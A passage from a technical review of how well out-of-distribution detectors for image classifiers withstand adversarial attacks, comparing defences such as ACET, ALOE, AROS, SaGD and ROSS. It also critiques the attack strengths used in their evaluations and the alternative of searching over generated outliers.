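For CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure improved ordinary detection by eight to ten points but scored slightly below the ordinary network after the attack. In each of the last two rows, it finished more than 40 points ahead, so the results don't support the common claim that good ordinary detection brings no robustness at all. House numbers and digits look very unlike the web images used as auxiliary outliers, which may let the network reject outliers by a wider margin. The attack may also have missed damaging images in flat regions. No useful certificate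 exists for these networks, so we can't tell how much of the lead is real.

The older attack's results also cast doubt on the newer figures. Bitterwolf and colleagues used a radius of 0.01, which lies between 2/255 and 4/255, and lowered the AUROC of softmax confidence on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to between 10.6% and 13.6% on three sets of photographs. Stoica and colleagues still measured 25.1% at 4/255, even though the larger radius gives the attacker more room. The networks and outlier sets differ, but a single search of 40 steps is also much weaker than the 2020 attack, so the 57.8% at 2/255 may well be too high.

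### Large pre-trained models

Small networks trained only on CIFAR-10 might fail because they have seen few kinds of image. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Stanislav Fort tested this possibility with a large vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The network was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and then trained further on CIFAR-100. With a Mahalanobis score, it separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 98.0%, above the roughly 96% that people achieve.

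Fort also tested a relative Mahalanobis score. It subtracts the distance $D_0$ between the input's features and a single Gaussian fitted to all the inliers together, so that, with $D_c$ as the distance to class $c$,

$$s_{\text{rel}}(x) = \max_c \; -\big(D_c(x) - D_0(x)\big)$$

Suppose an outlier is at distance 100 from the closest class and 80 from the overall cloud of inliers. A perturbation that reduces both distances by 50 raises the ordinary score from −100 to −50, but the relative score stays at −20. To raise the relative score, an attacker has to move the features toward one class more than toward the overall cloud.

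In the next table, CIFAR-100 is the inlier set and the attack raises the scores of 128 outliers at a radius of 1/255.

| Detector | Outliers | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| Mahalanobis | House numbers | 99.4% | 34.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | House numbers | 97.2% | 43.2% |
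| CLIP with class names | CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | Below 10% |

Pre-training on a huge image collection evidently didn't prevent the collapse. The relative score was much more robust than the ordinary one against CIFAR-10, but it lost most of that advantage against house numbers.

Averaging the scores of two networks also helped. Fort combined the transformer with a hybrid network and attacked the average. With Mahalanobis scores, the two networks had AUROCs of 56.1% and 54.9% after separate attacks, and the pair had 68.7%. With relative scores, the separate figures were 69.8% and 68.5%, and the pair had 78.6%. (The paper prints the pair's loss as 9.05 points, but subtracting its own AUROCs gives 19.05.) An average is harder to attack because a single image has to raise both scores:

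$$\max_{x'} \frac{s_1(x') + s_2(x')}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\max_{x'} s_1(x') + \max_{x'} s_2(x')}{2}$$

The two sides are equal only if the same image is the worst case for both networks.

All of these figures could be too high. For the Mahalanobis comparison, Fort took 30 signed steps of 0.0003 without projecting back into a ball, then interpolated to estimate the score where the largest pixel change reached 1/255, after about 13 steps. Pixels that had changed direction by then had moved less than the limit allows, so a search that stayed inside the ball could have kept improving the attack. The relative score's lead might shrink under such a search.

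The resolution at which the images are altered matters even more. The network takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so Fort enlarged the CIFAR images before altering them, and the Mahalanobis AUROC fell to 41.3%. When he instead altered the original images of 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarged them, it fell only to 93.1%. The AUROC for the relative score was 71.8% at the higher resolution and 90.1% at the lower one. The low-resolution test used only 32 outliers, but sampling error can't explain the Mahalanobis gap of more than 50 points.

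The two versions correspond to different attackers. Someone who submits a small file can't control the enlarged pixels separately, so the higher figures apply. If the detector receives full-size photographs, an attacker can set every pixel. Bitterwolf and colleagues altered the small images directly, so their results are more comparable to Fort's low-resolution figures than to his headline ones.

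### Vision-language and other foundation models

The CLIP detector in Fort's table needs no training on the inliers. A user supplies class names for inliers and for expected outliers, and the score is the image's highest similarity to an inlier name minus its highest similarity to an outlier name. An attacker can therefore change the score in two ways, by moving the image towards one set of names and away from the other. This may help explain why CLIP did worst, although Fort didn't test that explanation.

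Comparable small-ball attacks on newer CLIP-based detectors are hard to find in the 2025 and 2026 literature. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) reports that such detectors are more vulnerable to changes in the text than in the image. This finding is useful for choosing class names, but it is weak evidence about the worst case unless the image changes were chosen to raise the score.

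The closest recent attack is on a different foundation model and a narrower task. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) studies detectors that look for anomalies in images by comparing patches with those from a few normal examples. The score is a nearest-neighbour distance between features from DINOv2, a large pre-trained image model. With four normal examples, the paper's defence improved whole-image AUROC under a white-box attack by about 27% over the undefended detector. AUROC can't exceed 100%, so the undefended detector averaged at most about 79% under attack, or 73% if the gain is in percentage points.

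### Why the scores collapse

One explanation is that the scores are simply too steep. Inside each region where a ReLU network is linear, the score of an outlier at distance $\tau - s(x)$ below the threshold reaches the threshold at a radius of

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\tau - s(x)}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

where $g_i$ is the slope for pixel value $i$. With a distance of 0.5 and slopes that add up to 100, the radius is 0.005, or little more than one grey level. *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) makes a similar argument and proposes penalising the length of the gradient during training.

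Fort's comparison of resolutions supports this explanation, because it left the network unchanged and varied only how many values the attacker could set. There are 442,368 values at full size instead of 3,072, so many more small effects can add up. But the formula stops working when the ball extends beyond one linear region. For example, the two-pixel network from earlier had a higher score near the outlier even though the gradient at the outlier was zero.

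Stoica and colleagues offer a second explanation: a network behaves erratically on unfamiliar inputs, so its scores are less stable around outliers than around inliers. They measured how much GEN scores varied across 25 noisy copies of each image. If the scores of outliers vary more, the variation alone should work as a detector. On CIFAR-10 it did, with an average AUROC of 70.5%. The average was 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet, which means that inlier scores usually varied more than outlier scores on those two datasets.

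They describe stability as a fundamental difference between the two groups, but their results contradict this on two of three datasets. The CIFAR-100 detectors still failed, with GEN's AUROC at 5.9% when the attack raised outliers' scores at 8/255, so greater instability around outliers can't be the general cause of these failures. Results under random noise are also a poor guide to worst-case performance.

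A third explanation is that nothing in ordinary training discourages high scores near outliers. Even Outlier Exposure lowers confidence only on the auxiliary images. Bitterwolf and colleagues' ACET network is the most direct test, because it shared Outlier Exposure's architecture and source of auxiliary outliers but trained on attacked versions of them. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 at a radius of 0.01, its adversarial AUROC was 74.5%, compared with 11.0% for Outlier Exposure. Longer training can't explain the difference, since ACET trained for 100 epochs and Outlier Exposure for 420. A stronger attack might lower ACET's figure, but it would have to remove more than 60 points to close the gap.

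## How detectors built to resist the attack score

ACET does better under attack than Outlier Exposure because it searches for worst-case outliers during training. Most later defences build on this idea, but they differ in which images they alter and where they get their outliers. ROSS needs no new training and uses random noise instead.

### Training on worst-case outliers

Hein and colleagues trained ACET by solving

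$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CE}(x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \; \max_{z' \in B(z_j)} \log \max_k p_k(z')$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, CE is the classification loss on an inlier $x_i$ with label $y_i$, $z_j$ is an auxiliary outlier, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. This is a min-max problem. For fixed weights, the inner maximum picks the image around each outlier that gets the highest confidence. The outer minimum looks for weights that keep this confidence low and still classify inliers correctly. Training alternates between the two:

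1. Draw a batch of inliers and a batch of auxiliary outliers.
2. Run a few steps of PGD from each outlier to raise the network's confidence.
3. Hold the resulting images fixed and change the weights slightly to lower the whole loss.

The third step does not account for the possibility that the new weights have a different worst-case image. This does no harm if the search found the true maximum, because a small change in the weights then affects the maximum, to first order, only through the score of the image already found. If the search misses the maximum, training lowers the score of one image while a higher-scoring one remains elsewhere in the ball. The network can also reduce its loss by becoming flat around the outliers, which makes the search fail without making the detector robust. GOOD avoids both problems by training on a proven upper bound on the maximum score in the ball.

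A linear score shows what this training changes and why it can hurt ordinary detection. Suppose the score is $w \cdot x$, and the average inlier and the average outlier differ by $d_i$ in pixel $i$. If each weight has the helpful sign, pixel $i$ adds $|w_i|\,|d_i|$ to the average gap between the two groups. An attack on the outliers removes $\varepsilon |w_i|$, which leaves

$$|w_i|\,\big(|d_i| - \varepsilon\big)$$

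At a radius $\varepsilon$ of 8/255, or about 0.031, a pixel with a difference of 0.05 still helps. A pixel with a difference of 0.01 helps in the ordinary test but does harm under attack, so training on worst-case outliers pushes its weight towards zero. Many such pixels together may carry much of the information that improves the ordinary test score. If the attacker also lowers the inliers' scores, a pixel helps only when its difference exceeds $2\varepsilon$, or about 0.063, so even the pixel with a difference of 0.05 does harm.

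Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked an ACET network trained on CIFAR-10. Its adversarial AUROC was 88.0% against house numbers and 74.5% against CIFAR-100. ACET has no useful certificate, so both values are only upper limits on its worst-case AUROC.

### Attacking both sides and choosing better outliers

ALOE, from Chen and colleagues, adds a search around each inlier:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{x' \in B(x_i)} \big(-\log p_{y_i}(x')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_{z' \in B(z_j)} D(z')$$

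where $D(z')$ measures how far the class probabilities at $z'$ are from an even spread. The inlier search tries to make the network misclassify the image, whereas an attack on the detector would lower its confidence in every class. Training against misclassification still protects the detector. If the correct class has a probability of at least 80% throughout the ball, the network's confidence is at least 80% there too.

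ALOE picks its auxiliary outliers at random, which can leave the boundary in the wrong place. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) explain why with a one-dimensional example in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*. With numbers added, suppose inliers lie between 0 and 0.9, real outliers lie evenly between 1.1 and 2.1, and an attacker can move any point by 0.1. Only a threshold of exactly 1.0 separates the two groups under attack. If the training outliers start at 1.5, every threshold from 1.0 to 1.4 separates the training data under attack. With a threshold of 1.4, the detector would accept 30% of the real outliers without an attack and 40% with one. Training outliers closer to the inliers would have ruled out this threshold.

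Several defences therefore try to find or make outliers near the boundary. ATOM picks outliers that are hard for the current network to reject. ATD, from Azizmalayeri and colleagues, trains a generator to produce outliers for a discriminator to reject. It evidently uses outliers from an external dataset too. Mirzaei and Mathis describe the generated outliers as a replacement for such a dataset, but their results table marks ATD as using one, and *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* lists pictures of food as ATD's extra training outliers. RODEO, from 2024, creates outlier images with CLIP and a diffusion model. The images are meant to be varied but close to the inliers in style and subject.

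### AROS and stable embeddings

Mirzaei and Mathis built their own detector, AROS, without any outlier images. They proceed in three stages:

1. They train a classifier on inliers altered by ten steps of PGD and then remove its last layer. The remaining encoder turns each image into an embedding, a list of features.
2. They fit a Gaussian to the embeddings of each class and sample points from its low-density edges. These points serve as artificial outliers.
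3. They train two further layers to separate the real embeddings from the artificial ones.

The first of the two layers is a neural ordinary differential equation. It treats the embedding as the starting position $z(0)$ of a moving point with velocity $dz/dt = h(z)$, and outputs the point's position at time 5. Mirzaei and Mathis want inliers and outliers to settle at different stable equilibria, which are resting positions that a point returns to after a small push.

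A single feature with $h(z) = z - z^3$ shows the intended effect. It has stable equilibria at −1 and 1, which we can assign to outliers and inliers respectively. Points that start at −0.5 and −0.3 are both within 0.001 of −1 at time 5, so the layer almost erases the difference of 0.2 between them. But a point that starts at 0.1 ends near 1, so the layer protects an outlier only if the attacker can't push its embedding across the boundary at 0.

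The training loss penalises speed at the training embeddings, so that they lie near equilibria. Two further penalties, on the Jacobian $J$ of $h$, are meant to make these equilibria stable. An equilibrium is stable if every diagonal entry of $J$ is negative and larger in magnitude than the other entries in its row combined. One of the penalties appears in the paper as $\exp(-\sum_i J_{ii})$, which shrinks as the diagonal entries increase. Minimising it would push them towards positive values, although the stated purpose is to make them negative. The minus sign is probably a misprint, and anyone reimplementing AROS from the formula would need to remove it.

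Mirzaei and Mathis tested AROS with 1,000-step PGD from ten random starts, raising outlier scores and lowering inlier scores within a radius of 8/255. With CIFAR-10 as inliers and CIFAR-100 as outliers, AUROC fell only from 88.2% to 80.1%. Adaptive AutoAttack, a stronger attack, lowered it to 76.4%, and PGD with a radius of 16/255 lowered it to 70.3%.

Two of the paper's own experiments give reason to doubt these figures. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced the stability loss with an ordinary classification loss and kept the other components, the AUROC under attack was only 17.6%. When they kept the stability loss but trained the encoder without altered images, it was still 56.7%.

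The second result is surprising because AROS bases its decision entirely on the embedding. If an attacker can give an outlier the embedding of an inlier, no later layer can tell them apart, however stable it is. Ordinary encoders seem to let attackers come close to this. When Mirzaei and Mathis attacked the Mahalanobis score of an ordinarily trained classifier in the same way, its AUROC fell to 4.3%, so an altered outlier's features were nearly always closer to a training class than an altered inlier's. Being close to a class doesn't guarantee a high AROS score, but this result suggests that the 56.7% may reflect the attack's failure to find the worst-case outliers.

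The moving point could itself cause such a failure, because it shrinks gradients as well as perturbations. In the one-feature example, the slope of the output is about 0.0004 for a start at −0.5 and 148 at the boundary. PGD uses only the sign of each slope, so a small slope doesn't hinder it unless errors from rounding or from solving the equation are larger than the slope.

A tester could check this by attacking the Mahalanobis score of AROS's own encoder and then passing the altered images to the complete detector. This would be a harder test than the three attacks Mirzaei and Mathis tried, which transferred images from other networks. Against CIFAR-100 at 16/255, those attacks left AUROC between 82.3% and 84.7%, so they were weaker than the direct attack.

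### Sharpness-aware geometric defence

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* also uses no auxiliary outliers. Its method, SaGD, trains on inliers altered by the Jitter attack, which rescales the logits, adds noise to its objective and pushes the output away from the correct label. The network maps images into two curved spaces, one spherical and one hyperbolic, in which each class should form a compact group. The detector scores an image by its distance to a nearby training example.

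The "sharpness-aware" part is a second min-max problem, with a ball around the network's weights instead of around an image. Leaving out the curved geometry, it is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \; L(\theta + \delta)$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $\delta$ is a small change to the weights. Each training step moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Training on altered images tends to make the loss change abruptly with the weights, and this procedure favours flatter regions where training converges better. A loss that is flat in the weights needn't give a score that is flat in the pixels.

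For CIFAR-10, SaGD had an average AUROC of 95.8% on unaltered images and 94.7% after ten steps of PGD at 8/255 on both inliers and outliers. The attacks almost certainly had the wrong target, although these look like the best results of any defence. With CIFAR-100 as inliers, PGD raised SaGD's AUROC from 87.3% to 88.1%. A search for the worst case can't raise AUROC, because each ball includes the unaltered image. In another experiment, the AUROC of a version trained on PGD images rose from 60.3% on unaltered images to 95.2% after an FGSM attack.

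The attacks came from a public toolbox used mainly against classifiers, and the SaGD paper doesn't mention changing them to target the detector score. It also reports an average AUROC of 72.6% for ATOM under PGD at 8/255, which conflicts with other groups' results. Mirzaei and Mathis, who attacked the detector score at that radius, found at most 5.6% on each of five outlier sets. SaGD may be robust, but its published AUROCs under attack shouldn't count as adversarial AUROCs.

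### ROSS: scoring noisy copies

Stoica and colleagues designed ROSS for classifiers that are already trained. It takes the median score of 25 noisy copies of the input and, if the median exceeds a cut-off $c$, adds a bonus that is larger when the copies agree.

The cut-off $c$ keeps ROSS from giving high scores to outliers whose underlying scores are steady but low, as it would if it divided the median by the spread for every image. That simple ratio had an average AUROC of only 39.0% on CIFAR-10 with the GEN score. Stoica and colleagues set $c$ at the 5th percentile of the medians for a held-out set of inliers.

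The next table shows AUROC when their attack raised outlier scores at a radius of 8/255.

| Base score | CIFAR-10, base alone | CIFAR-10, with ROSS | CIFAR-100, base alone | CIFAR-100, with ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 3.8% | 52.7% | 5.7% | 37.5% |
| Energy | 3.2% | 51.2% | 5.2% | 43.9% |
| GEN | 3.5% | 54.3% | 5.9% | 43.9% |
| fDBD | 17.9% | 58.8% | 11.0% | 44.7% |

The gains are large, but they start from very low scores. Even the best version, fDBD on CIFAR-10, accepts 82.0% of attacked outliers when it accepts 95% of inliers. On CIFAR-100, the attacked outlier scores higher than the inlier in more than half of pairs. ROSS does about equally well when the attack lowers inlier scores instead, with an AUROC of 59.1% for fDBD on CIFAR-10.

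The spread contributes less than one might expect from the design. The bonus applies only when the median is already above $c$, so at a threshold of $c$, ROSS accepts the same images as the median alone. That threshold should accept about 95% of inliers, so the two should also have nearly the same FPR95. This holds on unaltered images for GEN on CIFAR-100 (69.5% with and without the spread) and for fDBD on CIFAR-10 (40.3% with the spread and 40.1% without).

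For GEN on CIFAR-10, however, the spread lowers FPR95 from 53.8% to 45.8%. This can happen only if $c$ lies below the 5th percentile of the test inliers' medians, so that the usual threshold falls above $c$. Stoica and colleagues didn't report how the median alone does under attack, so we can't tell how much the spread adds to robustness.

### The adaptive attack on ROSS

The attack behind these results raised the base score of the altered image, but ROSS scores only noisy copies of that image. For a small colour image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a typical l2 length of about 5.5, while a perturbation at 8/255 has an l2 length of at most 1.7. The attack may therefore raise the score only in a region so small that almost every noisy copy falls outside it. A better attack would look for an image whose noisy copies score highly, for example by averaging their gradients.

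Stoica and colleagues reply that averaged gradients are too variable to help at their noise level, and that the base score gives a more precise direction. They cite earlier work that found no advantage in averaging unless the noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.5. They also ran an averaged-gradient attack on ROSS itself, for CIFAR-10 with five noisy copies at a radius of 4/255. It was weaker than the attack on the base score, with AUROC about 3 points higher and FPR95 about 7 points lower.

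This experiment shows only that the paper's version of the averaged-gradient attack did worse than the attack on the base score in this setting. It doesn't show that the base-score attack comes close to the worst case. Both attacks searched the same ball, so a search that reached the highest ROSS scores would have done at least as well as the base-score attack. The averaged-gradient attack therefore didn't reach those scores. The paper doesn't report how many steps the attack took or how many gradients it averaged at each step.

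Using five copies also limits the result, because an average of five gradients is still noisy and an attacker can average over many more copies than the detector uses. Stoica and colleagues have good evidence that the detector itself behaves much the same with five copies as with more. For GEN at 4/255, AUROC was 72.4% with five copies, 71.6% with 25 and 73.3% with 100, but all three figures come from the base-score attack, which is the attack in dispute.

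A more convincing test would start from the images that the base-score attack found, average the gradient over 100 fresh copies at each step, and keep the image with the highest ROSS score over many copies. With 40 steps, this would take 4,000 gradients per outlier, about as many as Meinke and colleagues used to re-attack ATOM and ACET. The test should use a radius of 8/255, at which the best version of ROSS reached an AUROC of 58.8%. Until someone runs such an attack, that figure is only an upper limit on this version's worst-case AUROC, and a drop of nine points would leave it no better than random scores.

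### Comparing the defences

The next table gives results for all the defences, with CIFAR-10 as the inliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested ACET, Chen and colleagues tested ALOE at 1/255, and Meinke and colleagues tested ATOM at 0.01. Mirzaei and Mathis produced the five rows marked "Yes", and only those rows are comparable with one another, because they use the same attack on the same two datasets. The ACET row shows only the value under attack.

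| Detector | Outliers | Radius | Attack | Side altered | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | Auto-PGD, 500 steps, and others | Outliers | – | 74.5% | No |
| ALOE | Six sets | 1/255 | PGD, 10 steps | Both | 98.3% | 91.3% | No |
| ATOM | House numbers | 0.01 | Auto-PGD, 500 steps, and others | Outliers | 99.6% | 8.6% | No |
| ATOM | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | PGD, 1,000 steps | Both | 94.2% | 1.6% | Yes |
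| ALOE | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | PGD, 1,000 steps | Both | 78.8% | 16.1% | Yes |
| ATD | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | PGD, 1,000 steps | Both | 82.0% | 37.1% | Yes |
| RODEO | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | PGD, 1,000 steps | Both | 75.6% | 37.8% | Yes |
| AROS | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | PGD, 1,000 steps | Both | 88.2% | 80.1% | Yes |
| SaGD | Six sets | 8/255 | PGD, 10 steps, probably on the classifier | Both | 95.8% | 94.7% | No |
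| ROSS with fDBD | Six sets | 8/255 | PGD, 40 steps, on the base score | Outliers | 86.6% | 58.8% | No |

Comparing scores across tests can be misleading, as the two rows for ALOE show. ALOE's AUROC is 91.3% in one test and 16.1% in the other, but the second test used a radius eight times as large, a much longer search and a harder outlier set. ALOE may also have been at a disadvantage if its training radius was still close to 1/255.

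Even the five comparable rows differ in more than training method. ATOM used a DenseNet, RODEO a CLIP transformer, and the other three a WideResNet. Network size doesn't explain AROS's lead, since a version with a small ResNet-18 still had an AUROC of 74.4% under attack. RODEO's low result probably isn't due to careless use, because Mirzaei was also RODEO's lead author. Mirzaei and Mathis point out that the original tests of ATD and RODEO combined several outlier sets, including handwritten digits, which are much easier to tell from CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-100 is.

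Their wider comparison contains a likely copying error. On two scene datasets, LSUN and iSUN, ALOE and ATD each have the same values whether the inliers are CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, both before and after the attack. Different networks wouldn't match on all eight values, so the averages for ALOE and ATD over all the datasets aren't reliable. The table above doesn't use these values.

### What the defences cost

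The most direct drawback of these detectors is that they are worse at detecting unaltered outliers. The trade-off is easy to see in ROSS because it depends on one setting, the amount of noise. With the GEN score on CIFAR-10, Stoica and colleagues measured a clean AUROC of 91.2% at a standard deviation of 0.025, 84.7% at their usual 0.1, and 58.8% at 0.25. With the strongest noise, an attack at 8/255 lowers AUROC by only about eight points, but the clean AUROC is already close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

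AROS shows a similar trade-off when the encoder changes. Switching to a transformer pre-trained on altered ImageNet images raised its clean AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 88.2% to 94.3% but lowered its AUROC under attack from 80.1% to 71.6%. Someone who expects few attacks might prefer the transformer.

Whether a defence also reduces classification accuracy depends on how it uses the classifier. ROSS leaves an existing classifier unchanged. ACET and ATOM change the classifier but alter only outliers during training. ALOE also trains it to resist attacks on inliers, which usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. AROS uses only the encoder of a classifier trained on altered inliers. An operator could keep a more accurate classifier for the predictions and run AROS beside it, but this would require a second network. ProoD also runs a second network beside the classifier, but a much smaller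 one.

Searching with ten steps of PGD makes training take about eleven times as long as on unaltered images, because each altered image needs ten gradient computations for the search and one more to update the weights. Mirzaei and Mathis report that training AROS on a workstation graphics card took 30 hours for CIFAR-10 and 430 hours for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure may be too low. It includes 15 hours for the first stage, which runs for 200 epochs and needs 110 million gradient computations. That's about 2,000 per second, which seems very fast for such a large network.

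ROSS needs no extra training, but it runs 25 forward passes per image. Stoica and colleagues measured an increase in processing time from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds per image, since a graphics card can process the copies of an image together. That is a fair estimate for a system that handles one image at a time and leaves most of the card idle. A busy server has no idle capacity, so its processing time per image could approach 25 times that of the base detector.

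Defences that train on outlier images also depend on which images they use. In Mirzaei and Mathis's tests with CIFAR-10 inliers, RODEO's AUROC under attack was 85.1% against LSUN scenes but only 37.8% against CIFAR-100. ATD scored below 40% against both CIFAR-100 and house numbers, but 59.8% against another set of scenes. AROS varied much less, from 80.1% to 86.4% over five outlier sets. Adding real pictures of food to its artificial outliers raised its CIFAR-100 result by only 1.5 points.

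Artificial outliers can overlap with the inliers, so Mirzaei and Mathis keep only sampled embeddings with a lower density than nearly all the real ones. When they relaxed this limit to the median density of the real embeddings, AROS's clean AUROC against CIFAR-100 fell from 88.2% to 65.4%, and its AUROC under attack fell from 80.1% to 53.0%. RODEO's generated images depend on outside data less visibly, through CLIP and the diffusion model, which were pretrained on very large image collections. Those collections may contain pictures much like the test outliers, which would make the test easier than one with truly new kinds of images.

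## What robustness inside the ball leaves untested

AROS and the other defences are meant to make a detector reject every image in a small ball around each outlier. A detector that did this could still accept the same outlier shifted one pixel to the left. Shifting a photograph by one pixel changes the values along its sharp edges by far more than 0.01 or even 8/255, so the shifted photograph lies outside the ball.

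Yoon and colleagues object that the balls around known outliers cover too few of the outliers a detector may be given. They also object that the changes inside the balls look like noise that rarely arises naturally and has little to do with what the picture shows. A ball of radius 0.01 around a small colour image fills at most $0.02^{3072}$ of the space of valid images, or about one part in $10^{5219}$. That figure overstates the problem, since nearly all of the space is meaningless noise, but the ball also excludes ordinary pictures such as the shifted photograph.

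### Searching among generated outliers

Their alternative, Evaluation-via-Generation, still looks for a worst case but replaces the ball with a set of plausible outliers. The set comes from a generator $g$, a function that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. They tried three generators:

- The affine generator takes an outlier from the test set, rotates it by up to 45 degrees, shifts it by up to 10 of its 32 pixels, scales it by a factor from 0.9 to 1.5 and slants it by up to 30 degrees.
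- The colour generator changes an outlier's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.
- StyleGAN2 is a network that learns to draw new images resembling a collection. After training on house numbers, it turns 64 numbers into a picture of a house number that isn't in the dataset.

A probability distribution over $z$ then favours images that the detector accepts:

$$p(z) \propto e^{s(g(z))/T}$$

where $T$ is a constant called the temperature. Yoon and colleagues rescaled each detector's scores so that inliers had a standard deviation of 1, and set $T = 1$. An image that scores two standard deviations above another is then $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely. Lowering $T$ concentrates the distribution on the worst case.

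To explore the distribution, they used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples by taking random steps:

1. Start from a random $z$ and score the image $g(z)$.
2. Change $z$ slightly at random and score the new image.
3. Accept the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $D$, accept the change with probability $e^{-D/T}$, and otherwise go back.
4. After 2,000 steps, return the highest-scoring image visited.

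The search accepts a change that lowers the score by 0.5 about 61% of the time, so it can leave a low peak and find a higher one. In one comparison on house numbers, it reached the highest score, while coordinate descent got stuck at a lower one. (The paper's appendix prints the acceptance rule with the opposite sign, which would steer the search towards images that the detector rejects.) With unlimited steps, the search would visit every peak, but 2,000 steps can miss the worst case, so these AUROCs are upper limits too.

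As a check, Yoon and colleagues ran the method on three detectors known to accept blurry or nearly uniform images, and it found such images.

### Results on house numbers

The next table gives AUROCs for six detectors with CIFAR-10 as inliers and house numbers as outliers. CSI learns its features without class labels or auxiliary outliers. The last column shows the share of inliers that scored above the worst image from 1,000 StyleGAN2 searches, averaged over five runs.

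| Detector | Unaltered | Ball, radius 0.01 | Affine | Colour | StyleGAN2 | Inliers above worst StyleGAN2 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 99.6% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.4% | 61.6% | 15.2% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 63.0% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% | 68.7% |
| Outlier Exposure | 99.7% | 56.6% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% | 17.7% |
| ACET | 96.6% | 90.5% | 75.3% | 86.8% | 42.5% | 13.0% |
| CEDA | 98.7% | 69.0% | 63.6% | 91.2% | 43.5% | 0.0% |
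| GOOD-80 | 94.3% | 71.4% | 56.5% | 66.4% | 51.5% | 16.1% |

Inside the ball, ATOM leads CSI by 36 points, but on generated images it trails CSI by almost 28 and does no better than Outlier Exposure. CSI has an advantage in the affine and colour columns because its training uses similar transformations.

The StyleGAN2 column measures something different from the others. An affine or colour search covers variations of one house number, like a ball, and the AUROC averages over the house numbers. A StyleGAN2 search doesn't start from a particular house number, so all 5,000 searches behind the AUROC cover the same images. If every search found a worst image, all the results would have the same score, and the AUROC would be the share of inliers above that score. The 61.6% for ATOM would fall if the searches ran longer, and the last column shows that it could fall at least to about 15%. To reject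 every generated house number found in a typical run, an operator would have to reject about 85% of inliers with ATOM and 31% with CSI.

The reversal also depends on the outliers. Yoon and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of celebrities' faces, and ATOM had an AUROC of 77.1% on the generated images, compared with 48.4% for CSI. But CSI still scored a larger share of inliers above the worst face, 32.3% against ATOM's 12.4%.

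### Whether a stronger attack changes the contrast

ATOM's 99.2% comes from the weak search discussed earlier, and Meinke and colleagues brought it down to 8.6%. ATOM is therefore a poor example of a detector that is robust inside the ball and weak outside it. CSI's 63.0% comes from the same search. A stronger attack would probably lower it too, since CSI's training includes no worst-case perturbations. We can't tell from these results which of the two is better inside the ball.

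The ACET results support the objection better. Yoon and colleagues used the ACET, CEDA and GOOD-80 networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues had published, so the earlier paper's full-access attacks were run on the same networks. ACET kept an AUROC of 88.0% against house numbers under those attacks. When the search could instead rotate, shift and scale the house numbers, ACET's AUROC fell to 75.3%, almost exactly that of the undefended Outlier Exposure network. As far as anyone has tested, ACET is robust inside the ball, but that robustness brought no visible benefit against these transformations.

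For the other two networks, the full-access attacks do more damage than the affine search, lowering CEDA to 25.7% and GOOD-80 to 48.7%, compared with 63.6% and 56.5%. Yoon and colleagues call the affine and colour searches surprisingly effective given how few numbers they vary, but the searches looked more effective than they should have because the ball attack used for comparison was weak.

### The case for keeping the ball test

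A detector that rejects a photograph of a house number but accepts a copy that looks identical has clearly made a mistake. The ball test is a minimum requirement, and the objection from Yoon and colleagues doesn't count against using it that way. They argue only that passing the test is poor evidence of robustness to other outliers.

A generated image may not clearly be an outlier. This problem hardly arises in the paper's experiments, because no rotation or change of colour turns a house number into a dog. But CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks and CIFAR-10 includes lorries, and a generator trained on CIFAR-100 might draw a vehicle somewhere between the two. The search would favour such images, because a good detector should give them high scores. Even a simple change of hue can turn an outlier into an inlier, for example if the inliers are ripe red tomatoes and the outliers are unripe green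 ones.

Generated images aren't always natural either. Yoon and colleagues found that the search sometimes led StyleGAN2 to produce noise instead of a realistic picture, which didn't happen when they sampled from it in the usual way. They couldn't prevent this, and kept the noise images because these were still clearly outliers. That is a fair reason to count detectors' failures on them, but including these images weakens the claim that the test covers only realistic variation.

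The ball also makes proofs practical, because it provides the interval for each pixel value that interval bound propagation needs. This method could also cover some of the other variations. For example, a brightness change might multiply every pixel value by the same factor between 0.5 and 1.5. If we divide that range into 100 steps of 0.01, each pixel value moves by at most 0.01 within a step, whereas its interval in a ball of radius 0.01 can be 0.02 wide. One hundred calculations would therefore cover the whole brightness range. Dividing all four colour settings in the same way would take 100 million calculations, and dividing StyleGAN2's 64 numbers would take far too many to run.

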